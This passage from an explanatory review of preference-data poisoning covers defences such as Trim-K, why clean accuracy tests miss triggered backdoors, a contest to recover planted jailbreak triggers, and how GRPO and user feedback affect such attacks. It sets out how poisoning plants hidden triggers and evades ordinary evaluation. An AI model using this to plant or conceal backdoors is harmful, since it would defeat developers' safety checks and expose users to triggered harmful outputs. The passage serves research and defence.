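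$$\big\|\nabla\tilde F-\nabla F\big\| \;\le\; \frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} \;+\; \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $\nabla F$ is the gradient of ordinary DPO on $N$ clean pairs, $\nabla\tilde F$ is the gradient of Trim-K on the attacked data, $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score and $\delta$ is the highest score left after trimming. The first fraction limits the effect of discarding honest pairs, and the second limits the effect of the remaining flips. The proof assumes a policy with fixed features and bounded parameters.

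This guarantee is weaker than it looks because, under the same assumptions, flips can shift the gradient of *undefended* DPO by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, which is smaller than the first fraction alone. A tighter version uses the actual effect of discarding pairs, but a developer would need the clean labels to calculate it. The researchers caution that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

In the main experiment, the researchers used a small text-embedding model to turn Reddit questions and answers into 384 fixed features, then learned only the weights on those features, without training a language model. They flipped 30% of the 160,000 training labels, a rate they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far selected methods ended up from ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, measured by average KL divergence (lower is better).

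| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| NR_DPO, for random label noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
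| DR_DPO, for noisy pairs | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO, for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs Trim-K discards. Against the targeted attack, it discarded only 42% of the flipped pairs and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement there came from the penalty, and adding Trim-K lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. WDPO did slightly better still, but it diverged almost as far from clean DPO on unattacked data.

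The two losses designed for noise, NR_DPO and DR_DPO, failed badly against the targeted attack. NR_DPO failed because its correction assumes that errors are independent. DR_DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits well, which can include the attacker's.

None of the four scenarios included a trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether these methods stop backdoors, and Trim-K's results give reason to doubt it. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random, Trim-K discarded about 30% of the flipped pairs, no better than chance. If it also did no better than chance against the random SUDO flips, discarding 5% of the pairs would remove only about 106 of the 2,127 poisoned ones. Trim-K might do better against Pathmanathan and colleagues' chosen flips, because those pairs probably contain very different answers.

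The flip rates tested were also much higher than those in backdoor attacks. The versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO on three datasets when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but most of the backdoors in the earlier experiments needed 5% or less. At lower rates, the distortion from the defence could outweigh the effect of the attack.

### Why clean tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs it hasn't seen. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test prompts contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is

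$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\, a_{\text{triggered}}$$

At a 5% poisoning rate, Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model was right on 74.4% of ordinary pairs and 28.2% of triggered ones. If one test prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, the backdoor would lower the measured accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, while chance alone moves a result on 2,200 pairs by about 0.9 points. The trigger would have to appear in roughly 4% of the test prompts for the drop to be distinguishable from chance, and a secret trigger hardly appears at all in a clean test set.

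Measuring accuracy on a held-out part of the developer's own data wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The test set would also contain some of the attacker's pairs, with their labels flipped, and a backdoored reward model agrees with those labels. Its accuracy on this test set would be about 74.3%, almost the same as on clean pairs.

Baumgärtner and colleagues likewise found that poisoning left ordinary accuracy unchanged, at about 72% to 73% on both of their datasets. *SAFER* describes a similar problem without a trigger. Flipping a few carefully chosen safety labels lowered a reward model's score on safety tests but barely affected its score on general chat, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the damage.

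A reward model's internal activity may reveal more about a backdoor than its accuracy does. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a trigger such as SUDO has reversed a ranking. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, a few of which become unusually active when the trigger is present. But the researchers trained the classifier on examples with and without the trigger, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

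### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Developers could also search the trained policy for a string that switches off its safety training. Rando and colleagues tested this approach in a 2024 public contest, "Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs". They used five versions of LLaMA-2 7B that they had poisoned at 25%, each with a different trigger.

Entrants received the five models, 42,500 preference pairs, a clean reward model for measuring harm and starter code. They knew that each model had a backdoor, and had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The clean reward model scored each model's answers to every test prompt with the submitted string added at the end, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. A team's total was the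 sum of the average scores for the five models.

| Strings added to the prompts | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

The winning strings caused about 91% of the drop that the planted triggers caused. Five of the 12 valid entries still had positive totals, and one was slightly worse than adding nothing. The runner-up found one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and missed another by an exclamation mark.

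The two best teams compared how five models, trained from the same base model on differently poisoned data, represented every token. Rando and colleagues point out that real developers are unlikely to have several such models. Tokens from a model's trigger appeared unusually often in its training, which shifted their representations. For four of the models, the winners used these shifts to cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. For a five-token string, that reduces the possibilities from about $3\times10^{22}$ to fewer than a billion.

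The third-placed team did not use this comparison. It used sample replies from an earlier poisoned model to search for strings that made harmful replies more likely. Its strings caused about 65% of the drop that the planted triggers caused, and had almost no effect on one of the five models.

A search can also turn up strings that nobody planted. For one model, the winners found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and led to even worse answers. A search is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but finding a string that produces harmful answers doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data, nor does a failed search prove that a model is clean.

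The contest was also easier than a real search because the poisoning rate was 25%, five times the rate at which the SUDO backdoor first appeared. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the methods would work at lower rates. A trigger made of common words, or one based on a feature such as a date, might leave much weaker traces in individual tokens.

### Collecting comparisons on the newest model

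Many experiments train once on a fixed dataset, but developers can keep collecting comparisons and retraining. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week with new human comparisons. This lets annotators correct the latest model's mistakes, and Rando and Tramèr think it might have prevented some of the broken text their policies produced. It wouldn't necessarily correct a backdoor, because honest annotators don't type the trigger and so never see the behaviour it causes.

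Using the newest model makes the attack harder, because an annotator can reward a harmful answer only if the model writes one. If each answer to a triggered prompt is harmful with probability $p$, a pair contains at least one harmful answer with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. If $p$ is 0.1%, only about one pair in 500 would contain one, and collecting 2,127 such pairs would take more than a million prompts. If $p$ is 5%, it would take about 22,000. The SUDO study avoided this problem by using existing pairs from models that were much more likely to give harmful answers.

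Repeated training could help the attacker in later rounds, though. If an early round makes harmful answers to the trigger slightly more common, the annotator will have more of them to reward in the next round. Their rate might climb from round to round, unless the developer restarts from a clean model and discards the old comparisons. The SUDO experiments ran only one round of collection, so they can't show how these effects balance.

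### Automatically checked rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, annotators don't score the outputs, so no preference label can corrupt the reward. This protects only the stage that uses such rewards. A backdoor from an earlier preference stage may survive, as the SFT backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* survived reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Guo and colleagues also corrupted the prompts to plant a backdoor during training with automatically checked rewards.

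Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use with such checks. Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their experiments on the grounds that it is "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". That is true of training that uses no preference labels, but it isn't a property of GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares their rewards:

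$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

GRPO makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The reward $r_i$ can come from a program or from a reward model trained on human preferences. If someone has poisoned that reward model, GRPO optimises the poisoned scores.

Duan and colleagues attacked two image generators by poisoning 2% of a preference dataset of about 45,000 pairs. One goal was to make strawberries appear whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. Across six such goals and two kinds of reward model, the poisoned reward models preferred the image with the planted content in 88% to 100% of test pairs, compared with 8% to 56% for clean ones. The attack carried over to the image generators under both GRPO and DPO, with a success rate of up to 96.88%.

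GRPO may even remove one obstacle a backdoor faces under PPO. Suppose one of 16 answers is harmful, and the poisoned reward model scores it above the other 15, which all get the same score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels the size of the lead, so the harmful answer gets an advantage of $A_i=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$ however small its lead. In practice the other scores would vary, and a very small lead would matter less.

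The rarity of harmful answers remains an obstacle. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain one. Likewise, when Duan and colleagues used online reinforcement learning on an image generator, they chose content that it already produced occasionally, because a reward can't reinforce something that never appears.

### Feedback from ordinary users

When developers train on ratings from their users, they lose several of these safeguards. The same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, and there may be no test questions to reveal a dishonest rater. If the developer also takes its reinforcement learning prompts from user conversations, an attacker can place the trigger in both the preference data and those prompts. *LLM Hypnosis* found only a modest effect from poisoned user feedback, but that attack tried to plant information without a trigger,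 so honest feedback could contradict it.

Developers could limit how much any one account contributes, or ask paid annotators to rank the answers again. Ranking them again would restore the separation between writing and ranking, but would give up much of the saving that makes user feedback attractive.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these safeguards a developer uses. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023. All five with public technical reports since August 2025 used RLHF, and the four whose algorithms were public all used both DPO and GRPO. For four other recent models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, they couldn't establish whether the developers had used RLHF. Their study also assumes that an attacker has access to the annotation workforce, which they say outsiders can't verify.

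Lambert's 2025 account of language-model training still includes human preferences. Some image-generation systems now use AI judges instead of human rankers. This removes the annotator an attacker might bribe, but a weakness in one judge could affect every label it gives.

The experiments are also little help in estimating how often anyone attempts such an attack, because from BadGPT onwards the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, usually in copies of public datasets, to measure what an attacker could achieve under stated conditions. A real backdoor that worked as intended would cause no visible trouble until someone used the trigger, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that preference data is clean.
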